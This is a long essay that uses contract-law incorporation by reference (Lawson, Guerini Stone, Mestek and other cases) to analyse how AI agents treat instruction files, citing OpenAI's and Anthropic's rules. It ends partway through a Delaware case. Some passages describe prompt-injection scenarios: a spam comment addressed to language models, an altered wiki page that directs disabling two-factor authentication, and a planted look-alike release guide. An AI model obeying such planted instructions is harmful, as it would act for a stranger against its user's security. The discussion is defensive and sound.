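# Incorporation by Reference and "As Amended" Clauses in Contract Law as a Model for AI Instruction Files

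## Contracts that refer to other documents, and AI agents that are pointed to files

In contract law, incorporation by reference lets the parties make a separate document part of their contract by referring to it instead of copying it out. The contract is the *main document*, the separate document is the *incorporated document*, and the words in the contract that refer to it are the *referring words*. If the reference works, the incorporated terms bind both parties as if they were written in the main document; otherwise, they don't become part of the contract.

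*G & G Builders, Inc. v. Lawson* (Loughry, 2016) describes an ordinary use of incorporation by reference in a contract for a house in West Virginia. In 2010 Randie Lawson needed a builder to take over construction of the house and finish it before winter. A representative of G & G Builders brought a twelve-page contract to the site, and both men signed it. The contract was a standard form published by the American Institute of Architects (AIA), a professional body. A note in the margin of the first page said that the AIA's 38-page "General Conditions of the Contract for Construction" was "adopted in this document by reference". The builder attached three exhibits to the contract but not the General Conditions, and never gave the Lawsons a copy of them.

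Contracts refer to other documents because copying them out each time would be slow, and the copies would end up differing. Standard conditions settle questions that come up on nearly every building site, such as who insures the work and how to price a change of plan, and few clients want to negotiate those afresh. Lawyers also already know the wording of a published form. For much the same reasons, a lease may adopt the rules of the building, and a supply contract may adopt a technical standard that runs to hundreds of pages. However, someone who signs a twelve-page contract can be bound by fifty pages of terms.

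Lawson discovered this in 2014. G & G Builders sued for $303,686.31 and asked the court to order the sale of the house. The Lawsons counterclaimed for defects and overcharging, and the builder then asked the court to send those claims to arbitration, a private hearing in place of a trial. The arbitration clause was in the 38 pages, and the twelve pages never mentioned the word "arbitration".

### When the reference works

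American courts usually require three things before they enforce outside terms, and the West Virginia court's version is strict. The main document must refer to the other document clearly enough to make the parties' assent to the reference unmistakable. (*Assent* means agreement as shown by words or conduct, whatever the person privately thought.) It must also describe the other document well enough to put its identity beyond doubt. Finally, the parties must have known of the incorporated document and assented to it, so that its terms cause no surprise or hardship. A general mention of another document is not enough. Some other courts are less strict about knowledge. California courts, for example, require only that the outside terms be known or easily available to the parties.

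G & G's margin note named its document by number and year, so there was little doubt which document it meant. But Loughry, writing for the state's highest court, found nothing to show that Lawson knew what the General Conditions contained, and the court refused to order arbitration. It took the test from its 2013 decision about U-Haul truck rentals. In that case, customers either signed a one-page contract under a line acknowledging receipt of a "Rental Contract Addendum" or clicked "Accept" on a screen with similar words. U-Haul's practice was to hand over the addendum, which contained an arbitration clause, only after the customer had signed. The court thought the mention of the addendum was too brief and too general, and it found the late delivery the most troubling fact.

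Both decisions concern arbitration, which affects how broadly they apply. The same court requires a clear and unmistakable agreement to arbitrate, whatever document contains the clause. It stated the three-part test as a rule for contracts in general, but it might have more readily accepted the incorporation of a more routine term, such as one about who clears away the rubble.

English law addresses the same problem by requiring notice. A party who relies on outside terms must have taken reasonable steps to bring them to the other party's attention by the time the contract was made. The standard illustration is *Olley v Marlborough Court* (1949), in which a notice in a hotel bedroom disclaimed responsibility for stolen property. The notice came too late because the guests had already made their contract at the reception desk. An English court asks what the hotel did to warn its guests, while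 the West Virginia court asks what the signer knew, but the answers often depend on the same facts, especially timing.

### Agents, principals and instruction files

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a terminal. Its *principals* are the people and organisations whose instructions it should act on. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith), the document in which the company Anthropic sets out how its Claude models should behave, adds that a principal is also someone on whose behalf the model acts. Claude's principals include Anthropic, the businesses that build products on Claude (which Anthropic calls operators) and the users of those products. The model may give considerable weight to other people's interests, but that does not make them principals.

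An *instruction file* is a document written to tell an AI agent how to do its work. The most common kind is kept in a software repository, the folder that holds a project's code and documentation, under a name such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md. These files are in everyday use. OpenAI's advice to developers, *Rethinking skills and prompts for GPT-6 Astra*, treats AGENTS.md as something to revisit along with prompts.

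Most of the difficulty comes from how a file reaches the model. The *Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2025), the company's public description of how it wants its GPT models to behave, defines a conversation as a list of messages, each labeled with its source: system, developer, user, assistant or tool. When the agent opens a file, a program fetches the contents and adds them to the list as a tool message. The model then runs again on the whole list, where both the user's request and the file's text may be full of imperatives. The label shows which program delivered the text, but not who wrote it or whether the user wants the agent to obey it.

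The writer of the file and the user of the agent may be different people with different aims. Churchill (2026), in *Open source set a trap in the file the agent obeys*, describes two Linux projects whose maintainers use instruction files to catch patches that nobody has read. A maintainer of NetworkManager, which handles network connections, added a line to the project's AGENTS.md requiring any bot that writes a commit message or a review reply to include the word "biblioklept", meaning a book thief. Automated checks search for the word. The instruction file for systemd, another basic part of Linux, requires an agent that changes source code to put a note at the top of the README, which a human must delete to confirm having reviewed the work. A contributor who submits unread patches would rather the agent ignored these instructions.

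The example from here on is a developer on a software team who tells an agent, "Prepare the release. Follow docs/RELEASE.md." A release is a finished version of the program for other people to install. A colleague wrote docs/RELEASE.md, a page in the team's own repository that lists the routine steps: run the tests, raise the version number, add an entry to the list of changes, and build the package. The developer has read the page, nobody has edited it since, and nothing in it would surprise someone who prepares releases for a living.

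### What two developers tell their models

By default, OpenAI gives files no authority. The 27 October 2025 edition of its Spec ranks instructions in a "chain of command": the company's own rules come first, then the instructions of the developer who built the application, then the user's, then certain weak defaults. Quoted text, images, file attachments and tool outputs come last and have no authority of their own, so the model must treat any instruction in them as information. In one example, a model filtering comments for spam should classify a promotion for PUGCOIN as spam, even though the comment includes a message to language models saying that it is "definitely not spam".

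The default no longer applies when someone higher in the chain delegates authority to the text. *Delegated authority* is authority that a document has only because a principal's instruction grants it, and the principal can limit how much it grants. In another of OpenAI's examples, a shop's developer shows the model a customer's written preferences and tells it to adapt its style to them but ignore anything that affects substance. The customer has asked the model to end every reply with a thank-you and to grant any shipping discount on request. The correct reply refuses free shipping and says thank you. OpenAI marks as wrong one reply that grants free shipping and another that leaves out the thank-you.

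Delegation can also be implicit. When a user asks a coding assistant to add a feature, OpenAI expects the model to act in line with AGENTS and README files and relevant code comments, even if the user mentions none of them. *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, a commentary on the first edition of May 2024, quotes the default in nearly its present form, but at that time only an explicit instruction could override it. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* date the loosening of this rule to October 2025, when the company clarified that relevant tool outputs may have implicit authority if this fits the user's intent and avoids unintended side effects. OpenAI's rule is now looser than the contract test on this point, because a user who only asks for a feature has used no words that refer to another document.

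OpenAI keeps implicit delegation from overriding the default by telling the model to use judgment. The model should ignore instructions that are clearly unrelated to the task and follow those that are clearly intended and low-risk. If an instruction might be intended but could do serious damage, the model should ask. In the remaining cases, it should make its best guess and state the assumption prominently in its final answer. The model should also consider where the text came from. OpenAI considers an AGENTS.md file in the current directory likely to be more trustworthy than a stuff.txt file in a downloads folder, and tells the model not to trust a random web page at all.

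An express instruction to follow a document does not settle whether an AI assistant should carry out every step in it. OpenAI imagines a user who tells the assistant to carry out new security procedures from a page on the company's internal wiki. An attacker has altered the page to include directions to switch off two-factor authentication and give outside accounts administrative access. The assistant should stop and ask whether the user means those steps. The user clearly identified the page, and the assistant read the right one, so the reason to ask is closer to the contract lawyer's worry about surprise.

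OpenAI published a newer edition of the Model Spec on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that the new edition reorganises the guidance around five values, beginning with faithfulness to human intent. A new subsection, "consider context carefully", deals with how conversations, memories and other evidence should inform the model's view of what people want, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new texts and judged the chain of command "fundamentally unchanged". One amendment that bears on files concerns the duty to control side effects, on which the advice about risky instructions relies. This duty used to be a rule that nobody could override, and is now a default that a user can explicitly set aside. A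 user could presumably tell the agent to follow RELEASE.md to the end without stopping to ask. Mowshowitz regrets the change, but reports an AI model's opinion that it makes little practical difference, given what users could already do.

Anthropic reaches a similar conclusion by different reasoning. In the text on the company's site in late November 2026, Askell and Carlsmith class documents, search results and tool call results as "conversational inputs", whether a principal supplied them or Claude fetched them. Claude should judge such inputs on their merits, trusting a well-established programming tool more than a poor website, and should treat any instructions in them "as information rather than as commands that must be heeded". If a user shares an email that contains instructions, Claude should not follow them directly, but should take their presence into account when deciding what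 to do under the guidance of its principals. The same applies to reports from other copies of Claude working under its direction.

This passage has no rule for delegating authority. Under OpenAI's scheme, a user can delegate authority to a file, and the file's contents then count as instructions. Under Anthropic's, the authority stays with the user, and the file is evidence of what the user wants. Contract law makes the same distinction, since a court may read an outside document to find out what the parties meant without making that document part of their contract. The two schemes should nearly always give the same result for RELEASE.md, because a user who writes "Follow docs/RELEASE.md" has given very clear guidance, and Claude would have to follow the file in order to follow the user.

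Both companies are describing aims, so neither document is a record of what agents do with the files they open. Cornelißen (2026), in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*, points out that the October 2026 edition still carries OpenAI's warning that its models in production "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec", and Askell and Carlsmith make a similar admission about Claude.

### Who stands where

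No published work seems to apply incorporation by reference to instruction files, so from here on, claims about how the doctrine applies to them are inferred from the contract cases unless attributed to a named source.

The developer who types "Follow docs/RELEASE.md" resembles Lawson signing the twelve pages. The typed request is the main document, and "Follow docs/RELEASE.md" are its referring words. The colleague who wrote the page resembles the AIA, which drafted the General Conditions for any number of building projects and was not there when Lawson signed. The agent has to do what fell to the judge in West Virginia, namely to work out what the signer adopted. The judge had briefs from both sides and six years of hindsight. The agent usually has a few seconds, and then it carries out its own ruling. (There are reasons to doubt that the roles match well enough to carry an argument, beginning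 with the absence of anyone in the builder's position, who gains if the outside terms bind.)

The comparison's most useful implication is that writing a file gives its author no authority over the agent. The AIA acquired no power over Lawson by writing 38 pages of conditions. If the reference had worked, those conditions would have bound Lawson only because Lawson agreed to them. In the same way, the colleague does not become one of the agent's principals by writing RELEASE.md, even if the file consists entirely of commands. Its instructions count only to the extent that the developer adopted them. Churchill objects that an instruction file is "not a contract" but an input that the agent will act on. That is true of the file taken alone, but it is equally true of the General Conditions, which the AIA sells in a later edition for $24.99 and which bind nobody until parties adopt them.

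The release example is easy as it stands. The developer named one file by its path, had read it, and asked the agent to follow it. These facts meet every part of the West Virginia test, and an English court would accept that notice was adequate. Under either company's rules, the agent should run the tests, raise the version number and complete the remaining steps. Small changes to the facts would make the example harder. The repository might hold two files called RELEASE.md, the developer might never have opened the one in question, or a colleague might have added a step that morning that deletes every earlier version of the program.

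## What counts as adopting a document, and which document is meant

A contract can mention a document without adopting it. For example, a lease might record that the tenant has seen a survey of the roof without the tenant promising anything about the roof. A contract can also state firmly that it adopts a document but not make clear which one. West Virginia's three-part test detects both errors, but they have different causes, and an agent that avoids one can still make the other.

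### Mentioning a document and adopting it

The Federal Circuit, the appeals court for many disputes over US government contracts, stated the difference unusually clearly in *Northrop Grumman Information Technology, Inc. v. United States* (2008). Logicon, a company that later took Northrop's name, leased the Army a software program called Omnicast through an existing Air Force contract. Before the lease began, Logicon drafted a "Letter of Essential Need", which described Omnicast as essential to certain Army computer systems. An Army employee signed it, apparently based on a sales presentation. Omnicast then did badly in tests at Fort Hood, and the Army stopped renewing the lease. Northrop sued for $570,000, arguing that the letter was a warranty and that the lease had incorporated it.

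The lease terms did not name the letter. They stated that, "as inducement for Contractor entering into this Agreement", the government had provided "required information relative to the essential use of the software". The judges thought this could describe the letter or any number of other messages and conversations. They also held that the sentence would not have incorporated the letter even if everyone had known it meant the letter, because it only reports that the Army provided some information. To incorporate a document, a contract must make clear that this is the purpose of the reference. Acknowledging that the document is relevant, as background law or as part of the negotiations, is not enough. The drafters evidently knew the usual language, since the same terms began with a statement that they were "hereby incorporated by reference in their entirety".

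In Northrop's case the reference was vague as well as weak. In the Federal Circuit's *Beacon Point Associates LLC v. Department of Veterans Affairs* (2025) it was only weak, because nobody disputed which document the contract meant. Beacon Point offered to lease a surgical navigation system to a hospital in Atlanta. Its quote came with terms under which the government "shall exercise all renewal options" if it had the money. The signed contract left renewal to the agency's discretion. It mentioned the quote once, in a box on a standard form that said the offer was accepted "as to items:" followed by a blank. The agency did not renew, and Beacon Point claimed about $637,000 and lost. Before signing, its representative had emailed the agency that the quote with its terms "needs to be part of the contract", but the court looked only at the contract's wording.

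Beacon Point's terms stayed out of the contract although it had insisted on them, but in *CSI Aviation, Inc. v. Department of Homeland Security* (2022) the Federal Circuit let in terms that a charter broker had played down. The broker wanted about $40 million for flights that immigration authorities had cancelled, relying on a cancellation charge in its standard terms. During negotiations it had told a government official that it was supplying those terms only for information. But a pricing policy that everyone agreed was part of the contract stated that the terms "will apply to all operations and are included for reference", and the court held that "will apply" was enough to incorporate them. The court left open whether another clause might override the charge.

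The Federal Circuit and courts in Florida and Oklahoma don't require "magic words" to incorporate a document. The sentence must, however, give the other document a role in the contract, so "will apply" is enough but "has provided" is not.

### Why courts disagree about "subject to"

"Subject to" is one of the most common ways to refer to outside terms, but it is a poor one. In the Florida District Court of Appeal's *Affinity Internet v. Consolidated Credit* (2006), a web-hosting contract was "subject to all of SkyNetWEB's terms, conditions, user and acceptable use policies", and gave the web address where these were supposed to be. One of the policies required arbitration, so when the customer sued, the hosting company asked for it. The court refused because "subject to", with nothing more, did not show that the parties intended to adopt the policies.

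The reasoning came from an earlier Florida case about a builder and a subcontractor. The judges in that case consulted a dictionary and concluded that "subject to" usually introduces a condition on one party's duty, not a promise by the other. If a sale is subject to a survey, the buyer can withdraw when the survey is bad, but nobody has promised to do what the surveyor recommends. However, the same dictionary entry also gives "governed or affected by" as a meaning, and a contract governed by a set of policies sounds very much like one that includes them.

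Ken Adams, who writes about contract drafting, raises a fair objection in Adams Drafting's *Language to Use When Making an Ancillary Document Part of a Contract*. If "subject to" did not bring in SkyNetWEB's policies, it is hard to see what else it was for. Adams still advises drafters to avoid the phrase. It can mean "subordinate to", which goes beyond incorporation, and in 1946 a California court refused to treat "subject to" an association's published rules as adopting them. Adams would instead write that the policies are "part of this agreement".

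That objection has much less force against the Oklahoma Supreme Court's *Walker v. BuildDirect.com Technologies, Inc.* (2015). Shannon and Eric Walker bought 113 boxes of hardwood flooring for $8,559.70 and alleged that it brought wood-boring insects into their house. Their two-page contract listed fourteen further terms in bullet points, including "All orders are subject to BuildDirect's 'Terms of Sale.'" BuildDirect had a document of that name on its website, which contained an arbitration clause, and argued that the quotation marks put the Walkers on notice. The court called this a "vague allusion". The contract itself already contained many terms of sale, so the phrase could have referred to those. The phrase also didn't mention the website, and Oklahoma requires both the identity and the location of the outside document to be beyond doubt.

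Courts also start from different rules. A Texas appeals court, which the Federal Circuit quotes, held in 2001 that the exact language is unimportant so long as the signed contract "plainly refers to another writing". SkyNetWEB's clause would probably have passed that test. The Florida court required some expression of an intention to be bound, and the Federal Circuit has taken a similar approach. An agreement can be subject to a body of rules without making each rule a promise that someone can sue over, and in 1988 the Federal Circuit refused to find that an agreement "subject to" the present and future regulations of the Farmers Home Administration had incorporated all of them as contract terms.

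It is hard to tell how much the phrase alone decided in the Florida case, because the hosting company's position had other weaknesses. The company never gave the customer a copy of the policies, and its own vice-president swore that the user agreement was at a different web address from the one in the contract. The company was also, once again, trying to enforce an arbitration clause.

### Finding the document

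In *Atlantic Fabrication & Coatings, Inc. v. ISM/Mestek* (2021), decided by the New Jersey Appellate Division, the seller, Mestek, had adopted its terms clearly enough. It offered two machines to Atlantic, which wanted to make heating and ventilation ducts. Its quotation made the sale subject to the "Seller's Machinery Terms and Conditions of Sale posted on the Seller's website" and gave the home page address. A finance company bought the machines and leased them to Atlantic, and Mestek received $134,000. One machine malfunctioned, and repairs did not help. Atlantic sued for lost profits, which an expert put at between $212,146 and $353,577. Mestek relied on paragraph 16 of the online terms, which ruled out such claims and appeared on the eighth of ten single-spaced pages.

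Atlantic's owner, Ehren Steingart, swore that he had looked for the terms on the website and could not find them, and nobody contradicted him. No link on the home page had the title given in the quotation. At the foot of the page, in its smallest type, was a link labeled "Terms & Conditions", in a row with "Terms of Use" and "Non-Machinery Terms & Conditions". The link led to a document called "Machinery Terms and Conditions of Sale", but a visitor could easily have taken it for the rules of the website. The judges accepted that Mestek might have meant "Seller's" as a description and not as part of the title, but thought that this at best made the reference ambiguous.

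The trial judge had ruled for Mestek because the quotation gave plain notice of further terms and a single click led to them. The appeals court agreed about the notice but reversed because the quotation did not let Atlantic identify the document beyond doubt. Steingart could have asked the sales manager for a copy, but Mestek could more easily have attached one to the email containing the quotation or linked directly to the document. The judges could think of no reason to omit a direct link except to make the terms harder to find. Their opinion is unpublished and binds only the parties, but its reasoning and the cases it compares are still useful.

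In one of those, a 2018 federal decision about Avis, the rental agreement referred to a "Rental Jacket", but the document Avis relied on was titled "Rental Terms and Conditions". That reference failed too. But the Fifth Circuit's *One Beacon Insurance Company v. Crowley Marine Services, Inc.* (2011) shows that titles don't have to match exactly and web terms don't have to be a click away.

Crowley, a barge owner, sent a repair firm called Tubal-Cain a work order issued "in accordance with" its purchase terms. The order gave their location as Crowley's web address followed by "documents & forms", which would not have worked if typed into a browser. To find the terms, a reader had to go to the home page and click through "Documents & Forms", "Vendor Relations" and "Purchase Order Terms and Conditions". The terms were in roughly four-point type and required Tubal-Cain to insure Crowley and cover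 injury claims arising from the work. A subcontractor's employee had allegedly suffered a severe electric shock on the barge. Tubal-Cain's president had read the order but had never visited the website.

The terms still bound Tubal-Cain. The court held that the standard for notice is "reasonableness, not perfection". The trial judge had found the website easy to navigate and the president "internet savvy", and the president admitted that he could have reached the terms at any time. Crowley had put the same notice on the front of its orders for eight earlier jobs, and the terms had not moved or changed in that period. When Mestek cited this case, the New Jersey Appellate Division replied that the number of clicks was not the issue. Tubal-Cain had to click more often than Steingart did, but unlike Steingart, it had directions.

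The two results are consistent on the question of which document was meant. A sincere search that fails is good evidence that the reference was inadequate, and the party who searched was not bound. Tubal-Cain was bound because it never looked and so had no such evidence. Whether people should be bound by what they could have read is a separate issue.

Drafters can avoid the problem. In *International Star Registry of Illinois v. Omnipoint Marketing, LLC*, a 2007 case in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, the invoice gave the full web address of one page of general terms, and the customer certified above the signature that it had read and agreed to them. The New Jersey Appellate Division, which describes the case, thought the address established which document was meant and the certification established that the customer knew of the terms and agreed to them.

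A contract can adopt a document firmly and still not identify it well enough to incorporate it. In *Alpert, Goldberg v. Quinn* (2009), a New Jersey Appellate Division case, a law firm's letter to its new clients offered details of its charges "upon request" and said that its "standard billing practices and firm policies" would bind them whether or not they asked. The policies filled eighteen single-spaced pages. Under them, the firm charged 12 percent interest on late bills and billed clients for its time in any dispute about its own fees. The clients asked to see the policies about seven months later, when they were already arguing with the firm. The court held that the letter had not incorporated the policies, because it described them too loosely, gave no date or publication number, and came with no sign that the clients knew what was in them. ABA Journal's *Not Sending Clients Copy of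 Retainer a Costly Mistake for Law Firm* reports that the decision reversed an award of $163,000.

### Verbs that point an agent at a file

People usually refer an agent to a file with "see", "read" or "follow", without much thought, rather than with the contract phrase "hereby incorporated by reference". These verbs divide fairly well into those that acknowledge a document and those that adopt it. The table gives the most natural reading of each verb when the developer says nothing else about the file.

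| Instruction | What the developer wants | Should the agent carry out the file's steps? |
|---|---|---|
| "Read RELEASE.md." | The agent should know what the file contains | No |
| "Keep RELEASE.md in mind." | The agent's work should not conflict with the file | No, but it should respect any limits there |
| "See RELEASE.md." | The file supplies something missing from the request | Only if the steps are what is missing |
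| "Use RELEASE.md." | The file is a procedure, a template or a source of facts | Only if it is serving as a procedure |
| "Follow RELEASE.md." | The agent should do what the file directs | Yes |

"Keep in mind" is the closest phrase in ordinary speech to "subject to". If a developer writes, "Fix the login bug, and keep RELEASE.md in mind," the agent should avoid renaming a script that the release depends on, but it should not prepare a release. It would be a similar mistake to treat "read" as "follow". If a developer asks the agent to read RELEASE.md and judge whether it is out of date, the agent should give an opinion, not change the version number and build a package.

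The main request determines whether "see" or "use" adopts a file. A dictionary can't settle this, any more than it can for "subject to". Adams's question works better: if these words don't adopt the file, what are they for? In "Prepare the release. See docs/RELEASE.md", "see" has no other plausible purpose, because the developer has asked for a release and pointed to a list of release steps. In "Write a blog post about how we ship software. See docs/RELEASE.md", the file is a source of facts for the post, and running its commands would be absurd.

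Some references are weaker even than "see". A developer might remark that "the team wrote up some notes on releases a while back". Like the recital in Northrop, this is only a report that information exists. The agent would be sensible to look for the notes and may learn something from them, but the developer has not told it to follow them.

Given OpenAI's rule on implicit authority, a weak verb such as "see" will rarely count against a file like RELEASE.md. The verb matters more for a file that an agent would otherwise have no reason to obey, such as a document in a downloads folder. Telling the agent to "see" that document gives it a reason to open the file, but not to act on the contents as "follow" would.

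The Federal Circuit ignored Beacon Point's email because the parties had signed a final text and the court took its meaning from that text alone. That rule should not carry over to agents, because a conversation with an agent has no such final text. If the developer wrote ten minutes ago that everyone must now release by the steps in RELEASE.md, then "see RELEASE.md" adopts those steps, and an agent that ignored the earlier message would misread the instruction. The developer can also rule the file out. Northrop's lease stated that its terms were the entire agreement, which gave the judges a further reason to exclude the letter, and "do these three things and nothing else" has much the same effect on a file of further steps.

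### Two files that could be "the release guide"

Suppose now that the docs folder holds two files, RELEASE.md and release-guide-old.md, and the developer types, "Prepare the release. Follow the release guide." The developer has clearly adopted a document, but the words "release guide" match the name of release-guide-old.md, while RELEASE.md seems to fit the task better. An agent that only searched for the developer's phrase would pick the file marked as old.

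The New Jersey judges would probably say that this reference fails. The gap between "the release guide" and "RELEASE.md" is at least as wide as the gap between Mestek's two titles, and here there is a rival document as well. Still, courts don't treat every conceivable doubt as a real one. In the charter broker's case, a lower tribunal had complained that the broker's terms were a moving target, since they might have gone through many versions. The Federal Circuit found only two relevant versions in the record, with identical wording on cancellation charges, and saw no reason to strain for ambiguity between them. (Which edition of a document governs is a harder matter when the editions differ.)

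An agent can easily borrow that approach, because it can open both files and compare them. If they list the same steps, the choice makes no difference and a question would waste the developer's time. If they differ, the agent can look for evidence of which one is meant. The word "old" in a filename is strong evidence, as is a link from the project's README, a recent edit, or a call to a script that no longer exists. None of this is conclusive, since teams sometimes keep using a file long after renaming it "old", but together these signs often leave little doubt.

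A second identifier can make a reference clear even when the first contains an error. Beacon Point had sent the agency two almost identical quotes, about seven months apart, with reference numbers ending in 01L01 and 01L03. The contract's reference, as the Federal Circuit reproduces it, gets a digit wrong, though not the one that distinguishes the two quotes. It also gives the date of the offer, and nobody disputed which quote the contract referred to. Similarly, a developer who has half forgotten a file's name can identify it as "the release guide we updated on Tuesday".

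The agent might also search and find nothing, as Steingart did. He assumed that the documents he had been given contained all the terms, and went ahead. This did him no harm, because when incorporation fails, the outside terms do not apply but the rest of the contract stands. Atlantic was therefore free to pursue its lost profits. But if an agent goes ahead without the developer's release guide, it prepares the release out of general habit. The agent should at least report that it could not find the guide, and it should not adopt a similar document in its place, such as another project's release guide.

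### Whether certainty is too much to ask

An obvious objection is that agents shouldn't be held to a standard that judges devised for signed contracts. People do not identify documents "beyond doubt" when they talk to assistants, and they shouldn't have to. A new colleague told to "follow the release guide" would work out which file it was, or would ask.

Much of the complaint is right, as courts' reasons for being strict help show. The New Jersey Appellate Division says it scrutinises incorporation by reference partly to discourage sharp practice. It quotes the legal scholar Royce de R. Barondes, who observes that a party can use incorporation by reference to gain rights it never bargained for. Strictness therefore falls on the drafter, who stands to gain from the outside terms and could easily have attached them. With an agent, the user chose the vague words and sincerely wants the file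 to count, so refusing to apply it would penalise the person the rule is supposed to protect. An agent, unlike a judge, can also ask what the developer meant before anything has happened.

The law is also less rigid than its language suggests. Freeman (2019), in *Passing Reference in a Contract to a 'Terms and Conditions' Page*, summarises a New York decision about a contract of 29 consecutively numbered pages, each signed by both parties, which referred in passing to a page of terms that the plaintiff had never seen. The court refused to enforce the missing page and called its standard "exacting". But it explained that the doctrine is based on the premise that the parties know the outside material so well that a mere reference is enough. On a team with only one release guide, "the release guide" satisfies that premise.

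The complaint is therefore correct about adoption. An agent should read "see" and "use" as a sensible colleague would, in light of the whole conversation, and should not require a particular form of words.

Identifying the document is different, because the user does not control what the folder contains. Anyone who can add a file to the repository can choose its name. If agents tend to obey whichever file best matches the phrases people use, someone with bad intentions will eventually add one called release-guide.md. The developer's loose wording would then benefit a third party, much as Mestek's loose directions would have benefited Mestek. Some strictness about which file the developer meant protects the developer. The danger is greatest when the better match was added recently or by a stranger.

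Asking is a good remedy, but a developer who starts the agent and goes to lunch may come back to find a question waiting and no work done. People who get too many questions also stop reading them carefully. Courts face a similar trade-off and require clearer notice when the stakes are higher. The Fifth Circuit accepts reasonable notice for ordinary terms but requires "specific and conspicuous" notice before one party must pay for the other's negligence. In an earlier case, it declined to enforce such a clause against a shipowner whose agent had signed a form "subject to all applicable tariffs, rules, and regulations" of three separate bodies. The form did not identify the tariff that contained the clause.

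An agent can adjust in the same way. If a wrong guess would only mean running the tests twice, the agent should follow the more likely guide and name the file in its final message, which is roughly what OpenAI tells its models to do with doubtful instructions. If RELEASE.md ends when the package is built, but release-guide-old.md also includes publishing it to every customer, the agent should ask before publishing. It can complete the steps the two files share while it waits for an answer.

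## How much of the document comes in

A contract can clearly adopt a document and identify it exactly, yet incorporate only part of it. The leading American case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Guerini Stone Co. v. Carlin Construction Co.* (1916), which concerned a post office and courthouse in San Juan, Puerto Rico. In December 1910, Carlin agreed to construct the building for the US government. A few days later, it gave the concrete and imitation sandstone work to a subcontractor, which Guerini soon replaced. The subcontract required work "agreeable to the drawings and specifications" of the architect.

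Guerini Stone's workers arrived in February 1911 but could not start on the building until October, because Carlin had not finished the foundations. The foundations then settled. In March 1912 the government stopped the job, and practically the entire building turned out to need underpinning. Guerini Stone ended the contract in May and sued for $45,797.45. Carlin answered that its contract with the government let the government change the foundations and suspend the work, and that the subcontractor was bound by those terms too. The trial judge treated the main contract as part of the subcontract, and the jury awarded $6,609.25, including $3,000 for tools.

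The Supreme Court reversed. Justice Pitney wrote that when the parties to a contract refer to an outside document for one purpose, they adopt it "only for the purpose specified". The subcontract referred to the drawings and specifications to show what Guerini Stone should build and how. It did not mention the main contract. The court also excluded one provision Carlin relied on that came from the "General Conditions" at the front of the specifications, even though the subcontract referred to the specifications.

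Carlin had also promised to supply everything else for the building without delaying the work, and a government right to cause delay would have contradicted that promise. It didn't matter whether Guerini Stone knew about the government's right, because knowing that a term exists is different from agreeing to it. Carlin could have negotiated for a matching term, presumably at a higher price. Pitney acknowledged that some courts in Minnesota, Michigan and Wisconsin had decided differently.

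Later courts have often applied the rule to building subcontracts. In Kansas, *Cuthbert v. Rickey* (1925) held that a reference to the architect's specifications required the supplier only to cut the stone in the forms they showed. Many subcontracts now expressly incorporate the main contract, but New York courts still read a general clause of this kind as covering only the scope, quality, character and manner of the work. In 2013 they refused to let a company claim extra costs under a "changed conditions" clause in another contract. But in *Auburn Custom Millwork v. Schmidt & Schmidt* (2017), which the Commercial Division Blog describes, the court held a supplier to a procedure in the main contract's specifications that required the architect's approval. Getting approval is part of the manner of the work, unlike a right to more money, which is a separate bargain.

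### General words and terms that do not fit

English courts have dealt with much wider references in shipping cases. A charterparty is a contract for the hire of a ship. A bill of lading is the document a carrier issues for the cargo, and it may pass to a buyer who has never seen the charterparty. In *Skips A/S Nordheim v Syrian Petroleum* (1984), the bill incorporated "all conditions and exceptions" of the charterparty, but the Court of Appeal held that these words did not incorporate the arbitration clause.

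Briggs (2015), in *Northrop Grumman Missions Systems Europe Ltd v BAE Systems (AL Diriyah C4I)*, explains that most of the reasoning depended on shipping practice and the special significance of arbitration clauses. But two of the judges gave more general guidance. Sir John Donaldson observed that wide words may bring in more than makes sense in the new contract, and that a court should then ignore the surplus. Lord Justice Oliver added that the point of a reference is to save writing the clauses out, so they take their meaning from the contract they enter. The court rejects a clause that clearly clashes with that contract, but may adjust the clause's wording to make it fit if the parties clearly wanted that particular clause. A bill of lading that names the arbitration clause is therefore much more likely to bring it in.

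Briggs had to make that kind of adjustment in a dispute unrelated to Northrop's Army lease. In December 2010 a British Northrop company agreed to supply BAE with 2,126 software licences for a Saudi defence project, in two batches a year apart, for £3,601,500. The short contract contained nothing about ending it early, but it provided that it "shall be governed by the terms contained within" an earlier agreement between Northrop and one of BAE's sister companies. That agreement let the "Purchaser" cancel for convenience on twenty days' notice, with fair compensation for costs. BAE cancelled, and Northrop argued that BAE had no right to do so.

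The borrowed terms needed some changes to fit. "Purchaser" meant the sister company, and it would have been absurd to let that company cancel BAE's contract, so Briggs read the word as including BAE. He treated the licence contract as one of the "Purchase Orders" that the earlier agreement allowed the purchaser to cancel, rather than as "this Agreement" itself. The earlier agreement expired on 31 December 2011, and on that second reading the licence contract would have expired too, with much of its software support still to come.

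Northrop's best argument was that cancellation at will does not suit a sale of a fixed number of licences at a fixed price. Northrop also argued that it had offered a discount only in return for the full order. Briggs dismissed this second point as a negotiating position, which could not be used to interpret the finished contract. He rejected the first because a buyer could sensibly want to cancel before the second batch arrived. The cancellation clause was therefore consistent with the rest of the contract, and BAE won.

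Briggs doubted that any of this was a special rule rather than ordinary reading. Still, the two approaches differ in what they include by default. Guerini Stone's subcontract mentioned the specifications while describing the work, so anything unrelated to the work stayed out. Northrop's contract referred to all the terms of the earlier agreement, so Northrop needed a reason to exclude one of them.

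### Documents that refer to other documents

An incorporated document often refers to a third one. The Delaware Court of Chancery followed such a chain in *John Merrill Lafferty, Jr. v. Corient Partners, LLC* (Will, 2026). John Lafferty, an investment adviser, became a member of Corient Partners in 2023. The company's governing agreement required disputes to go to the Delaware courts. In February 2024 Corient replaced it with the Fifth LLC Agreement, which required arbitration instead. After Lafferty resigned in December 2025 and joined a competitor, Corient began an arbitration in Miami. He asked the court to stop the arbitration because he had never signed the new agreement.

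In January 2025, however, he electronically signed an Equity Award Agreement to accept a new class of units in the company. It incorporated several documents "in their entirety", including a Notice of Conversion, and he ticked a box to confirm that he had read and understood the notice. The notice was a three-sentence email. Under its last sentence, his units could receive distributions "in accordance with the terms of" the Fifth LLC Agreement. That agreement had been available to him in an online portal since the previous March.

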